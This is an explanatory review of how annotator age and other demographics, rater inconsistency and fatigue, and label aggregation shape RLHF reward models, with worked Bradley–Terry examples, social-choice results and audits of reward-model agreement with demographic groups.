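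Two pools with similar demographics can produce different results. Maurer and colleagues randomly divided the 4,309 annotators of D3CODE, an international toxicity dataset, into two halves with similar characteristics. Only about half of the effects they found appeared in both halves. One of these was the effect of how much a person cared about protecting others from harm, which is an attitude rather than a demographic characteristic. In a fourth dataset, annotators' opinions on whether a comment should be removed predicted their toxicity ratings, but the two questions are almost the same.

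### Predicting one person's labels

Suppose that 50% of younger annotators and 40% of older ones prefer the bold response B to the savings question, and that the two groups are the same size. If you guess that every annotator chose the cautious response A, you will be right 55% of the time. Knowing their ages would not make your guesses more accurate, despite the difference of ten percentage points between the groups, because A is still the best guess for an older annotator and as good as B for a younger one.

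The ecological fallacy is treating a fact about a group as a fact about its members. Concluding that Maria must prefer A because she is 67 would be wrong about 40% of the time. Her answers to earlier questions about money would probably predict her preference better than her age would.

In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) found the same problem with real labels. They built models to predict how individual annotators would label toxic content, then added components for demographic groups. These components did not significantly improve the predictions.

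*Beyond Demographics*, by Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), is a larger test. It combines five datasets, including two parts of POPQUORN and the 350 DICES conversations, for a total of 147,648 labels from 2,614 annotators. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B, an open language model, to predict the rating that a particular person gave a text. They used the same kind of design as for a reward model, but varied the information about the annotator:

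1. One version received only the text.
2. Another also received the annotator's age, gender, race and education.
3. A third received the text and a number that identified the annotator.
4. The last received all of this information.

They tested each version on new texts from familiar annotators, and separately on annotators who were absent from the training data.

| Added to the text | Familiar annotators | New annotators |
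|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Small improvement | Almost none |
| Identifying number | Much larger improvement | Almost none |
| Both | About the same as the number alone | Almost none |

The models were scored by macro-averaged F1, which gives each possible rating equal weight, so a model cannot do well by always predicting the most common one. The scores were between roughly 0.2 and 0.5, where 1 is perfect, so even a model given the annotator's identity made many mistakes.

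Demographics should help predict a new annotator's ratings if people who share them rate alike, whereas an identifying number cannot. The small improvement from demographics for familiar annotators seems to have come from recognizing individuals. Demographics improved predictions mainly for annotators with unique profiles and gave no consistent improvement for those with common ones. In the offensiveness data, for example, only one annotator was an Asian man aged 30 to 34 with a college degree, so his profile identified him, but seventeen were White women in their fifties with college degrees, whose shared profile could not distinguish them. People with rare profiles may also have had unusual experiences that affect their ratings, but the researchers consider this explanation less likely because identifying numbers improved predictions much more than demographics did.

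The test is weaker for age than the total number of annotators suggests. The largest dataset, on sentiment, recruited only people over 50, and DICES records only three generations. In the other three datasets, the models tested on new people had learned from 182 to 354 annotators, so each age group had few members. Predicting a person's exact rating is also a demanding test, because a group can rate comments 0.2 points higher on average while most of its members' ratings stay the same.

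The finding also does not hold in every study. Fleisig and colleagues found in 2023 that demographics improved predictions of individual ratings, while annotators' ID numbers made them worse. But according to Orlikowski and colleagues, Hu and Collier found in 2024 that annotators' characteristics explained less than 10% of the variance in each of several datasets. Real group differences are still compatible with that figure, since a moderate difference of d = 0.5 between two groups of equal size explains only 6% of the variance. A reward model learns from pooled labels, so even a weak predictor of individual choices can affect its scores.

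### Asking a model to judge as a member of a group

A developer with few older annotators could ask a language model to judge responses as a 67-year-old would. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested such instructions on 23 open-weight models, using human ratings of intimacy, offensiveness and politeness from the same collection.

The comparison used whole distributions of ratings instead of averages. For one comment, four men gave offensiveness ratings of 2, 2, 3 and 3, and four women gave 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both groups average 2.5, but the women disagree with each other much more. The similarity score depends on how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far along the scale, to match the other. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the distributions are identical, and is 0.75 for these two groups.

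With no instruction about demographics, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. Adding a demographic profile improved the match for 10 of 11 base models. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, it improved the match for five, worsened it for five and made no difference for two.

The profiles brought the instruction-tuned models' ratings closer to those of White people and men, but further from those of Black people, Asian people and women. The largest drop was for offensiveness, where asking a model to judge as a Black woman lowered the similarity score by 0.087. The models exaggerated group differences or added false ones. Black annotators rated comments about 0.21 points above the overall average on the five-point scale, but the profile for Black people raised the models' ratings by 0.32. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet the profile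 for women raised the models' ratings by 0.16.

No age profile had a clear effect on the instruction-tuned models. But each text had only about six human ratings, spread across eight age groups, so an age group's "distribution" for one text was often a single person's rating. Averaging over thousands of texts reduces the noise but does not show how much people of the same age disagree about one text. The result is not evidence that a prompt can replace older annotators.

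### When people disagree with themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM for pairs of ratings that the same participant gave to nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of 683 such pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. A check in the same paper covered about 44,000 pairs and found differences of this size in 55%, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

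The same answer can get different scores even when preferences haven't changed. PRISM participants rated several answers to the same prompt, so a greeting might score 10 when the other answers were better and 100 when they were worse. A developer who used only the order of the scores would then lose no information about preferences.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the time a person's ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points. To measure inconsistency across the dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues took four steps:

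1. Three language models sorted the prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy. The researchers kept only the theme labels on which all three agreed.
2. For each theme in which a person had rated at least five prompts, they calculated the variance of that person's ratings.
3. They calculated the average variance for random sets of the same size from all of that person's ratings.
4. They divided the first variance by the second.

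A ratio of 0.5 means a person's ratings vary half as much within a theme as they do in general, and a ratio of 1 means the theme makes no difference. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average.

The researchers then simulated votes by five annotators at a time, counting a prompt as harmful if most of them rated it above 50. They report that removing the more inconsistent half of the annotators flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. But in their appendix, 17 verdicts changed when only the consistent half voted, and 11 changed when only the inconsistent half voted. If the 18.6% combines both counts, removing the inconsistent annotators alone flipped only about 11% of verdicts. Removing any other half of the annotators would probably have changed some close verdicts too.

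A high ratio also probably doesn't always indicate unreliable judgement. Someone can have good reason to give very different ratings within one theme, such as rating a question about the warning signs of self-harm as harmless and a request for methods as dangerous. The people with high ratios were also more permissive, so removing them may remove an opinion as well as noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether this filtering would improve a reward model.

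### Noise that looks like an age difference

Age did not predict inconsistency in PluriHarms. The estimated change in the ratio was 0.000 per year of age, with a standard error of 0.001. With only 97 annotators, the analysis could not rule out a difference of about 0.08 in either direction over 40 years, which is nearly as large as the standard deviation between annotators (about 0.09).

In another part of POPQUORN, Pei and Jurgens asked 459 people to highlight the answers to questions in short passages. People aged 40 to 59 scored higher for accuracy than the youngest group, while those aged 60 and over scored about the same as the youngest. If the middle-aged annotators were more careful, their preference labels might also contain less noise. But this analysis again lacked a baseline for each annotator.

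Two age groups with the same preferences could appear to differ if one group's labels are noisier. Suppose that 80% of both younger and older annotators prefer response A, the more cautious one. If younger annotators choose at random 10% of the time, A will receive 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77% of their labels. If older annotators choose at random 30% of the time, A will receive 71% of theirs, and they will look less cautious than the younger group.

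Random choices pull a group's result towards 50%, so researchers can distinguish them from a real preference. If older annotators chose at random more often, they would look more cautious on questions where most people prefer the bold answer, and less cautious on questions where most people prefer the cautious one. A real preference for caution would move their labels towards the cautious answer on both kinds of question.

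A more direct check is to show annotators some pairs of responses twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 others in between. Researchers could then compare how often younger and older people make the same choice both times before interpreting a gap between the two groups. This check would miss people who consistently misunderstand the instructions, because their choices would still match.

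### Fatigue and mood

Some changes in a person's preferences may follow a pattern. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that stressful working conditions could alter what annotators prefer. For example, someone who has spent the morning labelling violent material might prefer a more comforting answer in the afternoon. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but reports no measured effect.

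They write the annotator's state, s, into the Bradley–Terry formula. The reward model then learns from the average over all the states in which people worked:

P(A preferred to B) = average over s of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A,s − r_B,s)))

If annotators' moods vary independently around a stable preference, their effects will mostly average out in a large dataset. But if one employer's long shifts push everyone's choices in the same direction, collecting more labels under the same conditions will not remove the bias. Measuring agreement between annotators will not reveal it either, since they all share it.

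Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from ranking a model's responses. They propose auditing public models for a style that includes early and strong emotional validation. Finding that style would not show that strain caused it, because rested annotators may like it too. Comparing the same person's choices at different points in a shift would provide stronger evidence, but the preference datasets available to researchers rarely record workload, breaks or what the annotator did beforehand.

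These records would also help in studying age. If students label late at night and retired people label in the morning, tiredness could produce a gap that looks like an age effect.

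## How one reward model combines groups that disagree

When groups of annotators disagree, a reward model learns roughly the average of their choices, weighted by how many labels each group supplied. Reinforcement learning can then turn a small majority in the labels into a large one in the assistant's answers. Researchers have studied this step mostly through mathematical analysis, and their experiments mostly use artificial groups. The results show how a difference between age groups would affect a model, but not how large that difference is.

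### A pool with more younger annotators

In this invented example, younger annotators prefer a bold answer to a cautious one 60% of the time, and older annotators prefer it 40% of the time. Younger annotators supply 80% of the labels. The bold answer's share of all labels is then

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting gap between the two scores is ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24 in favour of the bold answer. If each group kept the same preferences but supplied half of the labels, the bold answer's share would be 50% and the gap would be zero.

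*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the same averaging applies to any number of groups. The training loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the average of the groups' probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the labels. If a pool had equal numbers of younger and older annotators but the younger ones supplied more of the labels, the prediction would still be closer to the younger group's probability.

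For two groups, the effect of the pool's composition is a simple product:

shift = (younger share of the pool − younger share of the target population) × (younger preference − older preference)

If half of the target population is younger, the shift is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, or six percentage points. A pool with no older annotators would raise it only to ten points.

Reward models seldom learn from many votes on one pair of answers. Most InstructGPT comparisons, for example, were labeled by a single contractor. But if annotators chose the bolder answer in 56% of many similar pairs, a reward model can learn to give slightly higher scores to the features that bold answers share. The calculation therefore describes an average over similar prompts.

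The average also ignores how strongly people feel, because each label records only which answer the annotator preferred. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) illustrates this with a hypothetical chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If those customers supply the labels, the chatbot learns to mention the grant less often, which helps most students a little but greatly harms the few who need it. Older annotators would be in a similar position if they thought a bold answer dangerous and younger annotators only mildly preferred it.

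### How optimization enlarges a small majority

As on the savings question, reinforcement learning at its optimum multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by exp(score gap/β). With β = 0.1, the gap of 0.24 multiplies the odds of the bold answer by exp(2.4), or about 11. If the model starts with equal odds, it ends up choosing the bold answer about 92% of the time.

With β = 1 it would choose the bold answer 56% of the time, as the annotators did, and with β = 0.05 it would choose it 99% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that without any penalty for moving away from the starting model, the model would give only the majority's answer. The paper proposes a different penalty that would make the model's answers match the annotators' preferences. In this example, that penalty would prevent the amplification but not the six-point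 shift caused by the pool's composition.

The table shows the same calculation for two age differences from earlier sections. For the question about lying on a form to get a sick parent treated sooner, the younger pool has the same age mix as the InstructGPT survey, and the comparison pool has the same age mix as American adults. The last row treats the average of the impulsiveness results from Taubenfeld and colleagues as a single question. Its younger pool is 80% people aged 18 to 34 and 20% aged 55 and over, while its comparison pool has equal numbers from each age group.

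| Answer | Labels: younger pool | Labels: comparison pool | Model: younger pool | Model: comparison pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold answer (invented) | 56% | 50% | 92% | 50% |
| Approving the lie | 48% | 44% | 31% | 8% |
| Impulsive action | 42.6% | 42.0% | 5% | 4% |

In the last row, optimization mainly amplifies a preference for waiting that people of all ages share, so the pool's age mix hardly matters. The mix matters most on questions where the labels split almost evenly.

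These figures assume that the model starts out equally likely to write either answer and that training reaches the optimum. If the starting model wrote the cautious answer ten times as often as the bold one, the factor of 11 would only make the two about equally likely.

A large change in the model's answers can also make a smaller difference to its users. In the invented example, a model that gives the bold answer 92% of the time would match younger users' choices about 58% of the time and older users' choices about 42%. The gap is moderate because many people in each group agree with the other group's majority.

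### Why more labels do not help

If 400 independent annotators each judge the pair once, the standard error of the 56% figure is √(0.56 × 0.44 / 400), or about 2.5 percentage points. With 40,000 annotators, it falls to 0.25 points. Adding annotators does not reduce the six-point difference from the balanced population, because the new labels come from the same mix of people.

Additional labels would help if they came from the underrepresented group. Of the 400 annotators, 320 are younger and 80 are older, so recruiting another 240 older annotators would make the two groups equal in size.

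A small workforce adds a different kind of error, because its mix of ages can differ from the population's by chance. If a developer recruits 20 people at random from a population that is half younger and half older, it could easily get 12 younger and eight older people, which would raise the bold answer's expected share to 52%. Collecting more labels from the same 20 people would not remove this error. A similar error may have affected Anthropic's 2022 dataset, which came mostly from a few workers.

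### More than two responses

When there are more than two responses, the majority's favourite can lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model trained on pooled labels ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the share of comparisons a response wins, averaged over all the other responses.

The proof has three steps:

1. Training changes the scores until each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one.
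2. Raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate against every opponent.
3. The response with the higher actual win rate must therefore end up with the higher score.

In another invented example, a user asks whether to leave a secure job for a start-up. Response A recommends leaving, B recommends working part-time at the start-up first, C recommends asking the current employer for a better role, and D recommends changing nothing. Sixty percent of the annotators rank the responses A, B, C, D, and the other 40% rank them B, C, D, A. The table shows each response's win rate.

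| Response | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 100% | 47% |
| D | 40% | 0% | 0% | – | 13% |

A beats every other response 60% to 40%, but B gets the higher score because it wins more of its comparisons on average. In the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model, B scores about 0.78 more than A. The reward model would predict that 69% of annotators prefer B to A, when only 40% do.

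If the 60% are the younger annotators, the reward model ranks the compromise, B, highest, even though most annotators prefer the bold advice, A. A would overtake B only if younger annotators supplied more than 75% of the labels. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this kind of averaging could partly explain why some models seem to give "the safe average". If so, a model's moderate advice is weak evidence that its annotators preferred moderate advice.

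The winner also depends on which responses the annotators see. If they compared only A and B, A would score higher. If the developer drew pairs at random from a larger set of responses in which A and B were equally common, B would score higher once C and D together made up more than 20% of the set, even if nobody's opinion changed. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that DPO has the same problem, even with unlimited data.

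Shirali and colleagues also found the effect in survey data. The Pew Research Center had asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. The researchers estimated how Republicans, Democrats and people without a party preference would score the four answers. The Borda count ranked the third answer highest, although it was no group's favourite. A modest change in how often each answer appeared in the comparisons gave a different winner. They selected this question from many, so the example shows that such reversals can occur with real opinions, but not how often they do. They report similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys.

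### Votes and verdicts

Some developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the reward model then ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the job example, A wins all three of its contests, so it would come first. Whether the assistant recommends leaving the job or starting part-time would then depend on how the developer processes the votes, even if the annotators stayed the same.

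Using majority votes also enlarges the effect of a skewed pool. If panels of nine annotators were drawn from the 80/20 pool, the bold answer would win about 64% of panel votes, compared with 56% of individual votes. The gap between the two answers' scores would grow from 0.24 to about 0.60 before reinforcement learning began.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF respects majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. This need not contradict the Borda result, because the recorded majority for a pair with only one label is one person's choice.

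### How closely real reward models follow the theory

The Borda result assumes unlimited labels, comparisons between every pair of responses and a separate score for each response. In *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out that annotators judge only a small sample of the possible responses and that the reward model must score responses nobody has judged. Results about elections therefore need adapting before they apply to reward models.

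A real reward model scores every response with the same set of parameters, so a change that improves its predictions on one comparison can worsen them on another. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can score one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. This happens when fitting a larger number of other comparisons changes the shared parameters in a way that reverses the order of the two scores.

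Siththaranjan and colleagues tested what happens when a real reward model learns from labels that follow different standards. They trained one reward model on the helpfulness half of Anthropic's dataset, one on the harmlessness half and one on both, then tested all three on prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher than the safe one in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

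This fits the averaging argument, since the combined model had no information about which standard each label followed. But annotators in the two halves had different instructions, which probably made their choices differ far more than a difference in age would.

### Can one reward represent several groups?

Chakraborty and colleagues argue that a single reward model cannot represent groups with different preferences, and that it will represent small and unusual groups worst. Their argument starts from the weighted average. They then prove a minimum distance between the parameters of the pooled reward model and those of a model that fits one group:

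distance ≥ ε(1 − η) / 4D

η is the group's share of the labels, and ε measures how much its preferences differ from the others'. D is a limit on the size of the numbers that represent a response. The minimum distance grows as the group's preferences differ more or as it supplies fewer labels.

The 80/20 example shows the same pattern. A reward model trained only on younger annotators would score the bold answer 0.41 higher, and one trained only on older annotators would score the cautious answer 0.41 higher. The pooled model scores the bold answer 0.24 higher, which is 0.16 away from the younger group's gap and 0.65 away from the older group's, about four times as far.

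Chakraborty and colleagues prove that an assistant optimized for the pooled reward must serve each group worse than one optimized for that group alone. They call this an impossibility result because no single assistant can fit every group perfectly, but it does not show that the loss is large. The loss could be small for groups that differ as little as age groups seem to.

In their first experiment, they trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. A program generated the labels, with 80% favouring positive reviews and 20% favouring short ones. The model trained on the pooled reward wrote positive reviews but did not keep them short. A review can be both, and a method designed to protect the worst-served group satisfied both groups, so the pooled reward had left out a preference that the model could have met.

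In a second experiment, Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to imitate annotators from two groups with different preferences. They varied the ratio of the groups and measured the reward model's agreement rate with each group, the share of that group's labels that the model's scores reproduced.

| Majority to minority | Agreement with majority | Agreement with minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
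| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the minority's loss occurred between 1:1 and 2:1. If real groups behaved this way, even a moderately skewed pool could reduce agreement with the smaller group to about chance. But GPT-4 was following written descriptions of each group's preferences, so the annotators it imitated probably agreed with others in their group much more than people of the same age agree with each other.

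*MiCRo* (2025) proves that a single Bradley–Terry model has an error on mixed groups that making the model larger or more flexible cannot remove. The error grows as the groups differ more.

### Replies to the impossibility argument

One reply is that the disagreement causes the problem, not the reward model. If half of users want the bold answer and half want the cautious one, an assistant that treats everyone alike must disappoint some of them. Chakraborty and colleagues accept that learning a separate reward for each group does not settle what a single assistant should do, and they propose maximizing the reward of the worst-served group.

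Shirali and colleagues object that preference labels do not determine which group is worst served. Suppose younger users score the bold answer 4 and the cautious one 2, while older users score them 1 and 2. The lowest score is 1 for the bold answer and 2 for the cautious one, so protecting the worst-served group means choosing the cautious answer. Adding 5 to both of the older users' scores leaves every preference probability the same, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between a group's two scores. But the lowest score is now 4 for the bold answer and 2 for the cautious one, so the same rule chooses the bold answer.

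The average score favours the bold answer in both cases. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, only weighted sums of the groups' scores avoid this problem, and they recommend the plain average across users. A developer could still protect the worst-served group by setting a common zero point, such as each group's score for the starting model's usual answer, but would have to choose it on grounds other than the labels.

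The average gives a small group no special protection. Shirali and colleagues and Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that a developer cannot calculate it from anonymous labels. A label records that someone preferred the cautious answer but not by how much. The developer would need to know more about who gave each label, or at least which labels came from the same person.

Another reply is that a single reward model can favor different answers for different users if the prompt describes the user. If one person writes that they are 25 and another that they are 67, the reward model can learn to score bold advice higher for the first. The impossibility argument applies only to disagreements that remain after annotators have read the prompt, so it doesn't apply when annotators of different ages agree that a 67-year-old should keep savings in cash.

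### When the direction of the bias is predictable

A developer can predict which way the annotators' ages will tilt a reward model if four conditions hold:

1. The pool's age mix differs from that of the users. A pool that is 80% younger is not skewed for a product whose users are also 80% younger.
2. The age groups' preferences differ in a known direction. Surveys of risk attitudes give a clear direction for investments. The studies of sacrificial dilemmas do not, because the American and some of the Chinese results point opposite ways.
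3. Enough prompts raise the issue. If 1% of 33,000 prompts, each with one label, contrast a bold answer with a cautious one, the 330 labels have a standard error of about 2.7 points, and a six-point tilt is just large enough to stand out. If only 0.1% do, the standard error is about 8.6 points, so chance could easily hide the tilt or reverse it.
4. The labelling rules leave the choice open. If the instructions tell annotators to prefer any answer that warns of a serious loss, and 90% of both groups comply, the age mix can affect only the remaining 10% of labels.

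These conditions are enough when there are only two answers to choose between. If there is also a compromise answer, the developer needs to know how often each answer appears in the comparisons, because some frequencies can lead the reward model to favour the compromise even when most annotators prefer bold advice.

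## What audits of existing reward models find

Open reward models agree with some age groups slightly more often than with others. In an audit of nine models, the gap between the best-matched and worst-matched age groups was 1.0 to 5.4 percentage points. Chance, differences in topic and careless ratings could explain much of this gap. Another audit compared seven other models with opinion surveys and found that the models ranked the age groups in a similar order. Neither audit can show whether the annotators' ages contributed to these patterns.

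### Agreement with real ratings

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on PRISM, whose ratings come with a profile of each participant. The study split each set of rated answers into pairs and checked whether the reward model ordered each pair as the participant did. If a participant rated three answers 80, 60 and 30, and the model scored them 2.1, 2.4 and 0.3, the model agreed on two of the three pairs, reversing only the first two answers.

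A group's agreement rate is the share of pairs rated by its members on which the model agreed with them. The agreement disparity for an attribute, such as age, is the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's. If a model agreed with people aged 25 to 34 on 64% of pairs and with people aged 65 and over on 60%, and every other age group fell in between, its disparity for age would be four percentage points.

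The nine models had between 2 billion and 27 billion parameters. The table gives the range of their disparities for seven of the nine attributes in the audit.

| Attribute | People in the smallest group | Disparity (percentage points) | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 3 | 7.8–16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 5 | 4.2–11.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 8 | 3.5–8.4 | 9 of 9 |
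| Region | 43 | 2.7–8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Education | 3 | 2.5–6.0 | 2 of 9 |
| Gender | 20 | 0.8–5.6 | 4 of 9 |
| Age | 95 | 1.0–5.4 | 8 of 9 |

The average disparity for age was 3.7 points. Li and colleagues observed that larger models tended to be fairer, but noted that the models' training data also differed. The largest model had the smallest disparity for age (1.0) but the largest for religion (16.1).

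The size of the age gap depends on the measure. The gap was only 0.5 to 3.0 points in weighted F1, which the paper also reports. Weighted F1 scores the model separately on pairs where the participant preferred the first answer and pairs where they did not, then averages the two scores.

A disparity of 5.4 points could mean that the model agrees least with the oldest participants or with the youngest. In PRISM's opening survey, people under 25 and people over 55 were among the groups whose stated wishes for a language model differed most from those of others. A pooled reward model might therefore fit them badly, although they may still choose the same answers as everyone else.

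### Small groups produce large gaps

Only three Sikhs and five Hindus rated answers in PRISM. The three Sikhs supplied roughly 140 pairs, so even if the pairs were independent, their agreement rate would have a standard error of about four percentage points. The 95 participants aged 65 and over supplied roughly 4,100 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 0.7 points under the same assumption.

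The disparity uses only the highest and lowest rates, which usually come from the smallest groups because their rates vary most by chance. If a model's true agreement rate were 65% for every group, a rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that chance alone would produce an average disparity of about seven points among the ten religious groups and 1.3 points among the six age groups. The nine models averaged 11.6 points for religion and 3.7 for age. Much of the difference between the religion and age disparities may therefore come from group size.

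Education shows the same problem. Its largest disparity was 6.0 points, higher than the largest for age, but the difference was significant in only two models. Unlike the disparity, the significance test takes group size into account.

The calculation probably understates the role of chance because the pairs are not independent. Each participant supplied about 45 pairs on average, and four answers to one prompt yield six pairs, so a single odd rating can affect three of the six. For the same reason, the published significance levels overstate the strength of the evidence. Resampling whole participants instead of pairs would give a more accurate margin of error for each age group.

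### Topics and careless ratings

PRISM participants chose their own topics, and reward models may predict preferences better on some topics than on others. Suppose that, for people of every age, a model correctly predicts preferences on 70% of pairs about factual questions and 58% of pairs about controversial ones. If 70% of younger people's pairs and 40% of older people's are about factual questions, and the rest are about controversial ones, the model's accuracy will be 66.4% for the younger group and 62.8% for the older group. That 3.6-point gap is about as large as the average disparity for age, even though the model is equally accurate for both groups on each topic.

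The type of conversation probably explains little of the gap in agreement between age groups. The share of conversations on a completely free topic varied only from 38% to 43% between age groups. Even if agreement were ten points higher in those conversations than in the others, the variation in their share would produce a gap of about half a point. Age groups may still choose different subjects within each type of conversation.

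An audit's purpose determines whether it should remove the effect of topic. *Benchmarking Group Fairness in Reward Models* (2025) argues that existing methods are inadequate when groups ask different questions. If a reward model scores medical answers inaccurately and older people ask more medical questions, an assistant trained on it will serve them worse, and an audit that gave every group the same prompts could miss this. But such a gap would not show that annotators' ages had shaped the scores.

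Careless ratings also lower agreement. A model that agrees with 70% of a group's careful choices will agree with 68% of its choices overall if members choose at random 10% of the time, and with 64% if they do so 30% of the time. Ties have a smaller effect. The formula records equal ratings as a preference for the second answer, so the model will match about half of them by chance. Three extra ties per 100 pairs would lower a 65% agreement rate by about half a point.

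### Different wishes, similar reasons

PRISM contains other evidence on whether age groups want different things. Before talking to any model, participants rated how much they cared about qualities such as creativity and safety. Li and colleagues found significant differences between age groups in the ratings for factual accuracy, safety, personalization and whether a model reflected the participant's values.

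Participants also said how much such qualities mattered when they chose one answer over another. Age groups did not differ significantly on any of the seven qualities, with p-values from 0.27 to 0.87. Gender groups differed significantly on six, so differences of this kind were detectable in the data.

Age therefore affected what people said they wanted more than the reasons they gave for their choices. The studies of risk show a similar contrast, with clear age differences in questionnaires but little or no difference in most tasks about money. If people of all ages choose answers for the same reasons, topic and noise become more plausible explanations for the gaps in agreement. But the reasons are also self-reports, and may leave out tastes that participants did not notice or that the seven qualities do not cover.

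### Answers written in the role of an age group

Another way to audit a reward model is to see which opinions it scores highly. Li and colleagues used 710 controversial topics, such as whether to legalize internet gambling. They told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine it was a member of a particular group and to answer in at most 50 words. A reward model then scored the answers.

| Role given to GPT-4o | Average score |
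|---|---|
| 18–24 | −5.43 |
| 25–34 | −5.37 |
| 35–44 | −5.39 |
| 45–54 | −5.56 |
| 55–64 | −5.64 |
| 65 or over | −5.58 |

The three younger roles scored higher on average than the three older ones. The largest difference in average score was 0.27, between the roles aged 25 to 34 and 55 to 64. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer with the younger role's average score would have a 57% chance of being preferred over one with the older role's average score.

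The evidence that this difference is real is weak. The p-value was 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05, and age was one of nine attributes tested. If there were no real differences for any of the nine, at least one result would still fall below that limit more than a third of the time. Comparing the roles question by question would be more informative, because each role could answer the same questions.

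Even a solid difference between age groups would reflect how GPT-4o portrays them, because no 60-year-old wrote or approved any of the answers. If GPT-4o makes older characters sound formal or suspicious of technology, the reward model may score that style lower, which would not affect real 60-year-olds who write differently. In the offensiveness ratings described earlier, language models playing demographic roles exaggerated some group differences and added false ones.

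The wording of the role seems to affect the score more than the character's age does. Answers from characters defined by religion averaged −6.86, compared with −5.50 for characters defined by age, a difference about five times as large as the biggest gap between age groups. Telling GPT-4o to answer as a Christian or an agnostic probably led it to bring religion into its answers, which the reward model scored lower.

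*Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), an audit of reward models for images, found that the race and gender of the people pictured predicted the scores the models gave. This bias concerns who appears in an image, and it could arise from annotators of any age.

### Reward models and opinion surveys

Elle used 493 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, on subjects such as science, politics and personal relationships, and the answers that real people of known ages gave, grouped into 60 demographic groups. The analysis compares groups on the same questions, so differences in topic are much less of a problem than in PRISM. Pew also weights its respondents to correct for unrepresentative sampling.

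The method has three steps:

1. The reward model scores every possible answer to a question.
2. The scores become shares. Each answer's share is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all the answers.
3. A formula compares these shares with the shares of a group's members who gave each answer.

The formula for alignment is

A = average over questions of [1 − (distance between the two sets of shares / largest possible distance)]

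so 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the worst possible one. For answers with a natural order, the distance is the average number of steps that people would have to move along the scale to turn one set of shares into the other.

One Pew question asks how likely it is that robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years, with four answers from "Definitely happen" to "Definitely not happen". Suppose a reward model's scores give these answers shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, in that order, and the shares among people aged 65 and over are 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. The distance between the two distributions is 1 step out of a possible 3, so the alignment is 0.67. If the shares among people under 30 were 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%, their distance from the model would be 0.5 steps and the alignment 0.83.

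### The order of the groups

The seven models differed in how well they matched people overall, but they tended to rank the demographic groups similarly. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.67 across all groups, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.91 among income groups, 0.80 among age groups, 0.42 among education groups and 0.30 among ethnic groups.

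Pew uses four age groups: 18–29, 30–49, 50–64 and 65 or over. With four groups, two models have a correlation of 0.8 if their orders differ only by one swap between neighbours. If seven models' orders were random, their average correlation would almost never be that high. But the correlation measures only how similar the orders are, so it doesn't show whether the models match older or younger people best.

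Elle concludes that the models best matched people from the American South with less formal education. They also matched people with family incomes below $30,000 well, but were a worse match for people with more extreme political views and members of some religious groups. None of these groups is defined by age.

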